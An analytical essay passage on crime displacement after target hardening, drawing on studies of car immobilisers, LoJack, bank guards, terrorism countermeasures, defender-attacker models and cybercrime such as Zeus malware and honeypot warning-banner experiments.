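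Professionals could still steal the key from a showroom, a jacket in a restaurant or the owner's house, or haul the car away on a flatbed truck. About ten years after the immobiliser arrived, thieves also learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Van Ours and Vollaard believe that only a minority changed method, but their evidence is anecdotal. Better evidence is that cars built up to ten years after the change had theft rates as low as those of the first protected cars.

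Among cars without immobilisers, those built in the last year before their model received one had a lower theft rate than those built earlier. They looked like the later, protected cars, so thieves may have avoided both. Van Ours and Vollaard lacked the data to confirm this, but we should expect it if displacement depends on thieves being able to tell which targets are protected.

### Why hidden protection can help the neighbours

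Economists had worked out the reasoning some years earlier. Charles Clotfelter's *Private security and the public safety* (1978) discussed how one potential victim's reasons for taking precautions can differ from those of victims as a group. Shavell's *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (1991) then built a model around whether a thief can see the precaution before choosing a target.

Shavell's examples are iron bars on a window, which a burglar can see from the street, and a safe, which he discovers only once he is inside. Bars may send the burglar to another house, which Shavell calls the diversion effect, and if he breaks in anyway, he may not have time to take as much. A safe can only reduce how much he takes. But if every household buys a safe, burglary pays less everywhere, so burglars do less of it. Shavell calls this the deterrence effect.

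Suppose a burglar is going to burgle one of ten identical houses, so each has a 10% risk. If one owner fits bars and the burglar rules that house out, its risk drops to zero and the risk to each of the other nine rises to about 11%. If all ten owners fit bars, the burglar has no reason to prefer one house over another, so each risk returns to 10% unless he decides the burglary is no longer worth it.

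In the model, a household spends an amount x on precautions. It faces a probability p of a break-in, and would lose goods worth s(x), which is smaller the more it has spent. It chooses x to make its total expected cost as low as possible:

p × s(x) + x

If precautions are hidden, one household's spending has no effect on p, so the household spends until the last pound reduces its expected loss by one pound. This is the point where −p × s′(x) = 1, where s′(x) is the change in the loss for each extra pound. If precautions are visible, spending more than the neighbours also lowers the household's own p, so it has a reason to spend more. If households agreed on a common level of spending, they would instead count the benefit of p falling for everyone as burglars became less active.

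Shavell concludes that people acting alone buy fewer safes than would be best for victims as a group, because each ignores the deterrence his own safe helps create. They may buy either too few or too many bars, because they again ignore deterrence but also gain from diverting burglars to their neighbours. If burglars could see exactly which house was weakest and always chose it, an owner with slightly better protection than the others would avoid burglary completely, so every owner would have a reason to buy more bars than the others.

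In the model, burglars know roughly how common safes are but cannot tell which houses have one. If burglars had no idea how common a hidden measure was, it might reduce what they take but would not deter them from trying.

### LoJack in two countries

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, American police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack, compared with about 60% of stolen vehicles overall. The cars carried no sign of the device, so thieves could not tell which cars to avoid.

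In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied the spread across American cities of Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter used to trace stolen cars. They estimated that every three transmitters in a central city prevented one car theft a year. Thieves could not tell which cars had a transmitter, so it did not steer them away from those cars in particular. Its owner received less than a tenth of the total benefit, and most of the rest went to other people whose cars became safer. Other crimes did not change appreciably, so there was no sign that car thieves had switched to them.

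Car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles after LoJack arrived. These are before-and-after comparisons, so some of the fall may have had other causes. LoJack may have reduced theft by making thieves fear a hidden transmitter, but it may also have done so by putting thieves in prison or depriving them of buyers. Police made arrests three times as often when a stolen car had a transmitter, and in Los Angeles the signals led them to 53 workshops that were stripping stolen cars for parts.

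When LoJack launched in Mexico, by contrast, thieves could find out from advertising which cars to avoid. Ford became LoJack's only customer there, and from 2001 installed it free in selected new models in four states. Dealers advertised which models had it, though the transmitter itself was still hard to find. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to follow four groups of cars.

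| Group | Thefts a year before LoJack | Estimated change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in the four states | 247 | −119 | ±4 |
| Same models in other states | 42 | +22 | ±10 |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | ±463 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | ±96 |

Theft of the cars protected by LoJack fell by 48%. Theft of the same models in states without LoJack rose by 52%. These extra 22 thefts a year equal 18% of the 119 that LoJack prevented. The increase was concentrated in the nearest third of those states, where theft of these models more than doubled. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes the pattern to the trade in stolen parts, in which a buyer who needs a part for a particular Ford cannot use one from another make.

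The 18% displacement estimate covers only thefts of the same models. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear evidence that thieves shifted to other models, but thefts of other models were so common that a shift would be hard to detect. In the four states with LoJack, the margin of error allows for a rise in these thefts of up to 165 a year, more than all the thefts LoJack prevented. The best estimate is a fall, so there is no reason to assume a rise, but total displacement could have been well above 18%.

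The contrast between the two countries fits Shavell's theory, but visibility was not the only difference between them. Over half of Mexican vehicle thefts took place at gunpoint, and the parts trade may have been stronger there. Mexico also provides a test within one country. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service, and only 60% did. Thieves could not tell who had paid. Theft of cars in their second year was still 44% lower, compared with 51% in the first. If the lapsed cars had lost all their protection, the reduction should have been about 31%. The margin of error includes 31%, and thieves may not have known that owners could let the service lapse, but the result suggests that paying owners partly shielded the others.

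### Thieves who can travel or change method

Bank robbers appear to move to other targets more readily than car thieves. Vikram Maheshri and Giovanni Mastrobuoni analysed every Italian bank robbery over a decade and the dates on which banks hired or dismissed security guards. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *When defense is not a public good* (2020), a guard lowered a bank's chance of a robbery by 35% to 40%, but more than half of this reduction was offset by additional robberies at nearby banks without guards. In an earlier Swiss study that Smith and colleagues describe, better security made the protected banks safer but left the total number of bank robberies unchanged.

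Robbers can easily see a guard, and the next branch has the same thing to steal. Bank robbery also takes some planning and nerve, so it probably attracts fewer impulsive people than joyriding does. Any of these factors could explain the higher figure. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni suggest that it could be worthwhile to require guards in dense urban markets and restrict them in sparse rural ones.

Payment card fraud illustrates how thieves might change their methods when a target is hardened. In 1998, before British banks had moved fully to chip cards, the criminologist Michael Levi thought that some fraudsters might turn to countries that still relied on magnetic stripes, such as Australia, or use cards stolen from those countries. A chip makes a card hard to copy, but it offers no protection when a buyer types the card number into a website. Fraud on purchases made online or by phone grew in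 Britain after chip cards arrived, but online shopping also grew, which would have created more opportunities for fraud even without chip cards.

When one type of crime becomes harder and another then increases, this does not show that the same people commit both. In a Canadian study that Smith and colleagues also describe, Mativat and Tremblay examined a sharp increase in counterfeit cards between 1992 and 1994. They found that the people making new cards were quite different from those who had been altering stolen ones. Counterfeiters needed to know specialists, such as people who could make the holograms, so a thief with stolen cards could not simply switch to counterfeiting. Showing that chip cards pushed fraud online would require similar evidence about offenders, or a comparison of countries that adopted chips at different times while their online sales grew at similar rates.

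Attacks by gangs that blow open cash machines are a stronger candidate for displacement across a border. German police have linked many attacks in Germany to gangs from the Netherlands, where banks had made their machines harder to rob and removed many of them. This is better evidence than a fall in one country's total and a rise in the other's, because it connects the same offenders to both countries. It still does not establish why the gangs crossed the border. Germany has far more cash machines, and a gang that lives an hour's drive away might have gone there whatever Dutch banks did.

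### When outsiders need an insider

A container port cannot keep everyone out, because thousands of people work there. Stricter checks at the gate stop strangers but not employees with a pass, and they make an employee's help worth more to a smuggler. This seems to have happened in the Rotterdam cocaine case that CREST found. Some employees of port companies or government agencies bypassed security checks for organised criminals, and others provided information or access cards.

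The Rotterdam case shows that new people can become involved after hardening, but not how often this happens. CREST does not report how many employees were corrupt before and after the measures. A growing cocaine trade would also have drawn in more employees, even without tighter security. Even if the new checks were the cause, they may have reduced smuggling overall, since traffickers now had to find, pay and trust somebody inside.

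Insider crime alone does not show displacement. In 2001 an Australian court convicted a former consultant to the country's finance department who had used another person's name and password to transfer A$8.7 million to companies in which he had an interest. He already knew the system and might have committed the fraud however well the department guarded against outsiders. To show displacement, a researcher would need evidence that outsiders had tried to get in, failed, and then approached an insider who could help them.

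How easily outsiders can recruit help depends partly on how work is organised. Smith and colleagues give the example of a vehicle registry where one employee at a single terminal now does work that several clerks once shared. A fraudster who previously had to trick or bribe several people now has to trick or bribe only one, though he may have to offer that person more. Stronger protection against outsiders may therefore be less useful if it leaves one employee able to give them access without anyone else's help.

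### The conditions for displacement

Five conditions make displacement more likely, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

- Partial coverage: some similar targets remain unprotected. This has the best support, from the risk to older cars in Britain and, less precisely, in the Netherlands.
- Visible protection: thieves can tell which targets to avoid. The theory is clear and the two LoJack studies fit it, but they come from very different countries.
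- Close substitutes: another target offers much the same reward. The Mexican parts trade and the Italian banks support this. Substitutes can be less obvious than a car of the same model, however. CREST found one study in which burglary of businesses rose after a property-marking scheme in homes.
- Transferable skill: the offender already has the abilities and contacts that the alternative requires. The evidence is mostly negative, from the Canadian card thieves who did not become counterfeiters.
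- Strong motivation: the offender wants the reward enough to accept more effort or risk. The weaker effect of immobilisers on expensive cars points this way, although thieves who steal to sell are also likely to be more skilled.

These conditions often occur together, so we cannot tell from the cases how much each one contributes. An Italian bank robber, for example, can see the guard, has an unguarded branch nearby and needs no new skill to rob it. If banks guarded every branch, he would have to find another crime or another way in, and his skill and motivation would matter more.

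Coverage and visibility mainly determine whether a thief can find another target, so they matter less to a thief who will not accept a substitute. A joyrider who can't start a new car can take an older car or a moped, but a thief with a buyer for a new executive car has to get hold of its key.

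## Do determined, organised attackers behave differently?

Terrorist groups sometimes change their methods when governments harden a target, but the evidence that they usually do so is weaker than one might expect for such committed attackers. Most of the offenders in displacement research act alone or in small gangs, choose quickly and can accept a smaller reward. A terrorist group may pursue one goal for decades, plan an attack for months and choose among thousands of possible targets. If determination and planning make displacement more likely, it should be more common among terrorist groups than among these other offenders.

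### Metal detectors and hijackers

From 5 January 1973, American airlines had to screen all passengers and their carry-on bags for weapons. Hijackers had seized, or tried to seize, 124 American airliners between 1968 and 1972. From 1973 to the autumn of 1976 there were 11 attempts.

The economist William Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), estimated how many more hijackings there would have been without screening. He used data up to 1972 to work out how hijackings varied with the chance of arrest, the chance of prison and the length of the sentence. He then projected that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings after 1972 if the chance of arrest had stayed at that year's level of 81%. He attributed a little over half of the reduction from this projection to would-be hijackers expecting to be caught at the gate. He attributed the rest to a higher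 chance of arrest once a hijacking had begun, which was partly due to Cuba's agreement in February 1973 to extradite or punish hijackers.

Few of these hijackers were terrorists. Until 1972 most wanted a free trip to Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. From late 1971 another 18 demanded a ransom and a parachute, and only one of them got away with it. Someone who wants to reach Cuba gains nothing by kidnapping a diplomat instead, so we can learn little from this group about how terrorists respond when one method is blocked.

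Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, analysed terrorist and non-terrorist hijackings separately. They classed 123 of about 820 attempts worldwide before 1986 as terrorist, mainly because the hijackers made political, religious or social demands. After metal detectors and airport police arrived in early 1973, the rate of non-terrorist attempts fell by about 63%. The estimated fall for terrorist attempts was 47%, but with so few cases the true change could be anything from a 76% fall to a 17% rise.

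Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures deterred ordinary hijackers but had no significant effect on terrorists. They acknowledge that the gap between the two estimates only weakly supports this conclusion, because it could easily have arisen by chance. The best estimate is that screening also reduced terrorist hijackings, but by somewhat less.

### What terrorists did instead

Hijackings may fall while other types of attack rise. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for such a rise in quarterly counts of transnational attacks (those involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. They counted each type of attack separately and predicted each quarter's figure from recent figures for all the types, because a group that uses its money and people on kidnappings may have less left for bombings later. They also included a variable in each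 prediction that was zero before a policy began and one afterwards. The policy's estimated effect is the immediate change in the prediction when this variable goes from zero to one. If one type of attack falls while another rises, this suggests that terrorists substituted the second for the first.

The main estimates come from *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003). Metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve aircraft, and 7 more assassinations. On these figures, the additional attacks outnumbered the hijackings they replaced, and Sandler considers them more harmful to society. This would be malign displacement on a large scale.

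However, different people probably carried out the hijackings and the later attacks. Landes counted 298 hijackings worldwide between 1968 and 1972, or about 15 a quarter. Sandler puts the average before 1973 at just over 16, so his series must include nearly all hijackings, including those to Cuba. If terrorists committed 15% of them, as in the longer record that Dugan and colleagues used, they were hijacking two or three aircraft a quarter. Even if their share was twice as high, they had far fewer than 14 hijackings a quarter to replace. The money and people needed for one hijacking might be enough for several kidnappings, but hardly for enough to explain 19 extra attacks.

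Another explanation is that terrorism was growing anyway. The switch picks up any lasting change that began around the start of 1973, whatever caused it. State Department figures that Sandler reprints show an average of about 290 transnational attacks a year in 1968–72 and about 400 in 1973–77. Displacement could have contributed to that rise, but so could new conflicts and new groups. Some terrorists may well have turned from hijacking to other kinds of hostage-taking, but we can't tell how many from these estimates.

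The evidence from embassies is more persuasive. The United States began fortifying its embassies and missions in October 1976, and attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. Enders and Sandler found that in the long run there were fewer barricade missions, in which attackers occupy a building and hold the people inside, but more assassinations. According to Sandler, the additional victims were diplomats and military personnel attacked after leaving the protected compounds.

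In this case, the blocked attack and its replacement had the same sort of victim, and the attackers only had to wait outside. This tactical displacement is therefore much more plausible than hijackers bound for Cuba switching to kidnapping. A murder is usually worse than a siege that ends in negotiation, so Americans abroad might have been no safer even if the number of attacks fell.

Terrorists also adapted to the security measures themselves. Sandler notes that they replaced metal guns and grenades with plastic guns and bottles of flammable liquid to get past metal detectors. Once the press described such a trick, any other group could copy it.

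### The case that opportunity limits terrorists too

In *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006), Clarke and his fellow criminologist Graeme Newman argue that governments should treat terrorism much as they treat other crime, by protecting vulnerable targets and controlling the weapons and tools that attackers need. They reject the idea that a determined terrorist will always find another way to attack. A hijacking, a suicide bombing and an assassination need different skills, equipment and local help and serve different purposes, so a group that can do one may be unable to do another or have no use for it.

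Clarke and Newman also criticised Enders and Sandler for assuming that terrorist organisations around the world are closely connected. In a global count, a kidnapping in Beirut can look like a substitute for a hijacking that did not happen in Miami, but it can be one only if the same organisation, or its allies, could have carried out either.

Even extreme motivation does not always lead to displacement. When suppliers in England and Wales replaced household gas with progressively less toxic gas, total suicides fell substantially, so many people who lost an easy method did not switch to another. The comparison with organised attackers is limited, because a suicidal crisis may pass within hours, whereas a terrorist group has months to find a new method.

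Clarke and Newman later helped to test their argument on the barrier that Israel began building along and inside the West Bank in 2002, during a wave of suicide bombings. The barrier combined fences, walls, patrols and checkpoints, and Israel built it in sections over several years. *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2016) used the Israel Security Agency's records of 17,706 attacks by Palestinians between 1999 and 2011. If bombers had simply moved, attacks should have risen near the unbuilt sections or against Israelis in the West Bank.

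Perry and colleagues found neither, except around Jerusalem. By early 2005, when about half the barrier had been built, suicide bombings inside Israel had almost stopped. Attacks on the Palestinian side fell as well. The agency's warnings of planned attacks did not decline, which suggests the groups still wanted to attack but could not. Around Jerusalem, where many Palestinians live on the Israeli side, attacks increased, with more firebombs and stabbings. Such attacks need nothing that a checkpoint would detect. Perry and colleagues think different people carried them out, because a stabbing does not take an organisation, as a suicide bombing does. If the barrier prompted these attacks, they were a form of perpetrator displacement.

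The barrier's effect is hard to isolate. Construction started near the peak of the violence, and attacks fell steeply before any section was in operation. Perry and colleagues attribute this early fall to the building work and the troops guarding it, but an unfinished fence does not stop many bombers, and violence often falls after a peak anyway. Israeli forces were also pursuing the organisers on both sides of the line. Arresting bomb-makers reduced attacks everywhere, which would have hidden any displacement the barrier caused.

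### Fewer attacks or deadlier ones?

If hardening targets in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had pushed terrorists elsewhere, attacks on Americans abroad should have increased. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, examined attacks from 1994 to 2013 and found that they fell both inside and outside the United States. Their explanation, similar to Clarke and Newman's, is that most groups hostile to America are fighting local conflicts and only a handful have ever managed an operation in a distant country.

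This is good evidence against a large shift overseas, but it doesn't show much about what displaced attackers do, because there were few foreign attackers to displace. The State Department recorded one transnational attack on American soil in 1999 and none in 1998 or 2000. The United States also invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and hunted al-Qaeda's leaders, which could have reduced attacks abroad regardless of any change in security at home.

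Counting attacks can also miss a change in how deadly they are. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, summarises a 2020 study in which the same researchers found that, after September 2001, a larger share of attacks on American targets abroad killed someone. The increase was 18% excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, and much larger including them. Attacks on non-American targets showed no significant change. The researchers regard the increase as an unintended result of American counterterrorism.

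The share of attacks that kill someone can rise without any attacker switching to deadlier methods. Suppose 25 of 100 attacks a year kill someone, and better security prevents 50 of the clumsier attacks that would have killed nobody. The fatal share rises from 25% to 50%, though no more people die. To distinguish this from escalation, we would need the number of deaths as well as the fatal share, and ideally each group's record before and after security improved.

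In an earlier study, Henda Hsu and David McDowall analysed attacks on aviation and American diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001 to see whether terrorists had used more force to overcome new protection. According to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017), attacks on these targets did not become deadlier. This does not contradict the embassy findings, because the embassy's defences do not protect a diplomat who is shot on the way home.

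Some terrorists seem to match their method to the target's defences. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*, which covers attacks in more than 150 countries from 1970 to 2016, reports that terrorists use suicide attacks more often against hard targets, and succeed more often when they do. A suicide bomber does not need to escape. But the paper mostly compares different targets, so it does not establish that groups took up suicide attacks because a particular target had become harder.

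Few of these studies would meet a strict standard of evidence. A systematic review that Public Safety Canada summarises found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism. It reported that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may displace attackers to other kinds of attack.

### The best target left

Economists have modelled the problem from the defender's side. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) explains that in these models, a defensive measure either raises the cost of an attack or makes it less likely to succeed. The government chooses its defences first, and the terrorists then choose what to attack. Protecting one site therefore changes how attractive it is relative to the others.

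Suppose a group is choosing among three sites. It values a successful attack on each one differently, and multiplies each value by the chance of success at that site.

| Site | Value to the group | Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected gain after the embassy is fortified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy | 100 | 60% | 60 | 20 |
| Hotel | 50 | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| Market | 30 | 90% | 27 | 27 |

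The value of a defence depends on the best target left to the attacker. Suppose the government fortifies the embassy and cuts the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 20%. The group's expected gain there falls by two-thirds, from 60 to 20. But the group can attack the hotel instead, for an expected gain of 40, so it has lost only a third. Cutting the chance of success at the embassy to 40% would have reduced the group's gain by just as much, and the rest of the money would have been better spent on the hotel. Once the expected gain at the hotel falls below the market's 27, the market needs protection too.

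*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) analyses a case in which the government does not know how the attacker values the sites. In the model, protecting one site more still makes an attack on the others more likely, and the government can sometimes do best by leaving a site undefended. Another paper with the same main title (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) found that a government may prefer a site to stay vulnerable even when making it safer would cost nothing.

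If the government and the group value the sites differently, the government may want the embassy to remain slightly more attractive to the group, because an attack on the hotel would kill many more people. In the example, that means leaving the chance of success at the embassy at 41%, so that the group's expected gain is 41 there and 40 at the hotel. To do this on purpose, a government would need a lot of confidence in its estimate of the group's preferences, and it would struggle to explain the decision to the embassy's staff.

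Bier and colleagues also found that the defender does better when one authority allocates protection across all the sites than when each owner protects only his own. The hotel's owner has no reason to consider the attacks that his guards divert to the market, just as Shavell's householders have no reason to consider the burglars that their window bars divert next door.

Some measures avoid the problem because they protect every site at once. Powell's model in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) includes border defences, intelligence and counterterrorist operations as measures of this kind. They would lower all three expected gains in the table. Sandler similarly concludes from the attack data that taking away terrorists' resources should reduce every type of attack, whereas a barrier reduces only one.

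These models usually assume that the attacker can choose any site, and Clarke and Newman's objection applies to that assumption. A small group with one bomb-maker and no contacts outside its own city can attack only a few sites, and once some of those are hardened, it may find none worth attacking. A government that assumes every group can attack every site will overestimate displacement and spread its protection too thinly.

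### Any target, or one particular secret

Spies also have few targets to choose from, in their case because they need specific information. A terrorist group that wants publicity can get it by attacking an embassy, a hotel or an airliner, so these targets can substitute for one another despite having little in common. A spy whose government wants the design of one missile engine gains little from breaking into a hotel or stealing the plans of some other machine. If the engine's maker improves its security, the spy must overcome the new security, find another way to get the same design or go without it.

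We should therefore expect less target displacement from spies than from terrorists, and more tactical displacement. Spies would still look for the best remaining option, but among routes to the same target instead of among sites. If a design is on the maker's network, in a supplier's files and in an engineer's head, securing the network makes the supplier and the engineer relatively more attractive. The closest parallel in terrorism is the American embassies, because the attackers wanted a particular kind of victim and reached them outside the walls.

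State attackers, like terrorists, can be patient and plan carefully. After its bomb in Brighton narrowly failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA told its enemies that "we have only to be lucky once". A spy similarly needs only one good copy of a design, and can try again if nobody notices a failed attempt.

The limits that Clarke and Newman found in terrorist groups apply less well to state hackers. Many of those groups were short of money, skills or contacts beyond their home region. A large state can train specialists for a new method, and its hackers can reach a foreign network without leaving home, so it has more routes to choose from. It may also have more to lose from exposure than a group that wants publicity, which could make it give up an attempt that a terrorist would consider worth the risk.

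A spy can sometimes choose between targets, for example when two contractors hold the same drawings or a rival's engine is nearly as good. Securing one target may then send the spy to the other.

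## Does displacement occur in cybercrime?

Cybercriminals move when someone blocks them, but researchers have mostly seen them switch servers and services, and have seldom seen them switch victims. There is little evidence on whether securing one computer sends attackers to another. Most of the data on movement come from police operations against criminals' own websites and servers. These operations remove the tools used in attacks but don't make potential victims harder to attack.

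### Place, distance and guardians online

Distance is one of the main reasons to expect little displacement. A burglar knows the area around his home, and a house across town takes longer to reach and carries more risk. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, asked how well such ideas apply to a computer network, where a hacker can move between linked points almost instantly. They think some writers go too far in arguing that there is no distance online, because a site that few others link to is hard to find and in that sense remote. Offenders also form habits online, learning the weaknesses of the services they use much as a burglar learns the streets between home and work.

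Ife and colleagues propose the "cyberplace" as the online counterpart of a street or building. It can be a website, an online service or a piece of software. They describe each cyberplace by its location, state and function, and hope researchers will use these to find the ones most likely to attract crime, as police do with hot spots. Guardians can be people, such as forum moderators and network administrators, or programs, such as spam filters and antivirus software. Target hardening includes passwords, encryption, firewalls and regular updates. It seems to matter online as it does on the street, since hackers broke back into outdated sites built with WordPress, a popular publishing program, twice as often as into up-to-date ones.

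The biggest difference is how easily offenders can move. Ife and colleagues call moving online effectively free compared with moving a criminal operation in the physical world. In their example, a spammer whose server ends up on a blocklist changes its address or domain name and carries on. He has moved only his own base and is still sending spam to the same people. Malware can make changing victims just as easy, by scanning a network for vulnerable machines without anyone directing it.

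Displacement doesn't always occur, even when attackers can easily switch targets. In the earlier example of ten identical houses, the burglar was going to burgle one, so bars on one house raised the risk to the other nine. Malware that scans a network of ten computers tries to infect all of them, so if one owner updates her software, the other nine face the same attack as before. Their risk rises only if the criminal can handle only a limited number of victims, for instance because somebody has to negotiate each ransom or launder each stolen sum.

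### Why most weak targets escape

Most people who ignore security advice come to no harm in a given year, though they would be harmed constantly if attackers could reach every computer for free and always chose the weakest. The Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). People who give security advice often assume that a person is only as safe as the weakest link in his defences, because an attacker needs just one way in. Florêncio and Herley argue that this describes one attacker pursuing one person. Someone who attacks people in bulk needs the attack to make money on average across everyone he targets, including those on whom it fails.

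Their example is a bank customer whose password is his dog's name. An attacker who knows the name can get into the account. But to exploit this weakness on a large scale, the attacker would have to find out the names of a million people's dogs, which would cost far more than the names are worth.

The condition for a profit is simple. Let c be the cost of trying one person, p the share of people on whom the attack works, and G the gain from each success. The attack pays only if

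p × G > c

Suppose it costs an attacker 10p to find out the name of one person's dog, one person in 1,000 uses that name as a bank password, and the attacker makes £50 from each account he opens. Trying a million people would cost him £100,000 and bring in £50,000, so he has no financial reason to try, even though a thousand of the accounts are vulnerable.

This means that people who improve their security can also protect those who don't. If each account yielded £200 instead, the attack would bring in £200,000, well above its cost. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 then choose better passwords. The attacker can't tell which ones, so he still has to research a million people, but his takings fall to £80,000. He gives up, and the other 400 are safe too. This is a diffusion of benefits, and it works for the same reason as Shavell's hidden safes. If the attacker could identify the 400 at little cost,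 he would target only them.

The argument is weaker where trying another victim costs almost nothing. A program can check a million computers for a known flaw for little more than the cost of checking one, so a few successes cover the expense. The value of c can also change. Automating the research into individuals would make more of these attacks profitable, and people who had been safe with a bad password would no longer be safe. Florêncio and Herley support their case with examples of insecure habits that are hard to exploit for money, but they do not track attackers from one target to another.

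Some attackers choose their victims one by one, and *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* applies similar reasoning to them. An attacker who spends time on each victim needs people worth much more than average, and has to be able to recognise them before he starts. He ignores almost everyone else, because attacking them would lower his average return. When a target becomes harder, we should therefore expect the bulk attacker to keep whichever victims are still easy, and the targeted attacker to look for another valuable victim. The targeted attacker may prefer a well-protected victim to a defenceless one with little to steal.

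### What ties a criminal to his method

Reaching a new victim is only one part of a cybercrime. A gang that steals from online bank accounts also needs malware that works on the bank's website, a way past the bank's checks, and people whose accounts can receive the money. It may have spent months finding partners it trusts. If the bank improves its security, the gang can easily reach another bank's website, but it has to redo some of this work to steal from accounts there.

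Zeus, a malware family that criminals used widely from 2007 to about 2012, shows both the effort of switching to a new target and how criminals reduced it. Zeus ran in the victim's web browser, stole login details and could alter the bank's pages to hide what it was doing. To attack a bank, a criminal needed a configuration file specifying which pages to watch, what to record and what to change. Hutchings and Clayton note that each bank required its own file and that these files were not trivial to write. According to *Configuring Zeus*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, this complexity seems to have limited the number of sites that criminals attacked.

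But not every criminal had to write his own files. Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues, in *Why Them?*, examined about 11,000 Zeus files to study which banks criminals chose. They found so much overlap that they suspected criminals of selling, sharing or stealing one another's work. Hutchings and Clayton, in *Configuring Zeus*, checked this against four years of posts on criminal forums and found all three. Some sellers also offered Zeus as a subscription service. A criminal who wanted to switch banks could therefore buy a file for the new one, if somebody had already written it. This would tend to send displaced criminals to banks that others were already attacking, rather than to banks that nobody had yet studied.

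The security company Dell SecureWorks counted more than 900 financial institutions in over 65 countries among the targets of banking malware in 2013. More than 70% of the malware it analysed targeted American institutions, and the number of targets in the Middle East, Africa and Asia was growing. Better security at American banks might have pushed gangs abroad, or gangs might equally have added foreign banks while still attacking American ones, which would be expansion rather than displacement. These figures can't show which happened. A researcher would have to follow individual gangs and see whether they stopped attacking a bank after it changed its defences.

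Attackers can also be tied to a payment service. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened in 2017 when PayPal closed accounts belonging to websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. The sites' revenue dropped significantly, and they switched to cryptocurrency while keeping the same business and customers. They were able to switch, but the lost revenue suggests that it cost them money.

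Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment, might be a good test of target displacement. Somebody usually has to negotiate with each victim, so a gang can handle only so many at once. If large companies improved their security, a gang might turn to smaller ones. A rise in the share of small victims would not be enough to show this, because the share could rise simply because attacks on large companies became rarer. Researchers would need to count the same gangs' attacks on small companies over time, since new gangs may start with small victims. The lists that gangs publish are a poor guide to these numbers because they mostly include victims who refused to pay.

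### Warning banners and decoy computers

The best experiments on cybercriminals use honeypots, which are decoy computers that researchers set up for hackers to break into. The hackers come by choice, and researchers can randomly vary what each one encounters. *Examining the crime prevention claims of crime prevention through environmental design* (Fisher, Maimon and Berenblum, 2021) summarises several earlier experiments by David Maimon and other researchers. In one from 2014, intruders who saw a warning banner left sooner on average. In another, a banner announcing surveillance made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits. In a third, intruders who saw both a surveillance banner and a monitoring program were more likely to try to erase their tracks. This response to the risk is a small case of tactical displacement inside a single computer.

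 Fisher and colleagues put 100 honeypots on the network of a Chinese university from November 2015 to February 2016. Each honeypot let an intruder in once he had guessed a common password or made enough attempts. It then showed him nothing unusual or confronted him with one of four measures. The trial recorded 9,061 sessions from 3,268 internet addresses. Dividing the totals by the number of addresses gives these averages:

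| What the intruder met | Addresses | Sessions per address | Commands per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 594 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Banner: an administrator looks after this computer | 737 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Banner: this computer is under surveillance | 561 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Banner: this computer belongs to the university | 766 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| A request to enter the password again | 610 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

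The banner about an administrator did best and was the only measure that made intruders significantly less likely to return. In that group, 32% of addresses came back, compared with 35% in the whole trial. This evidence is weak. The result for returning intruders only just reached significance, on a test that looked only for a decrease. A test comparing the number of sessions across all five groups gave p = 0.105, so differences this large would arise about one time in ten if none of the measures had an effect.

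Some of the intruders may have been automated programs, which a banner would not influence. Of the 4,829 commands the intruders entered, 4,472 were the same one, which downloads a file from another server, and that repetition looks automated. If so, the effect comes from a minority of intruders who were human, and the averages understate how strongly those people reacted.

Fisher and colleagues did not measure displacement, so they cannot tell whether an intruder who never came back gave up or broke into another computer. They see the abundance of other targets online as an advantage for anyone protecting one particular system, because a slight inconvenience may persuade a hacker to try elsewhere. They accept that such measures may not reduce the total amount of cybercrime.

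Stronger evidence on other measures is hard to find. For *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), the Dutch crime research institute NSCR looked for studies that measured cybercrime before and after an intervention and included a comparable control group. Only experiments with warning banners met this standard. Banners shortened intrusions but had mixed effects on the number of intrusions, how often intruders returned and how many commands they typed. Studies of antivirus software and employee monitoring did not meet the standard. Most of the techniques that organisations spend money on therefore had no good evaluation, even of whether they reduced crime at the protected target.

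In 2024 researchers matched the security controls in ISO 27002, an international standard for protecting information, to the techniques of situational crime prevention. The mapping can help an organisation notice techniques it has neglected, but it can't show that any of the controls reduces crime, or what attackers do when a control works.

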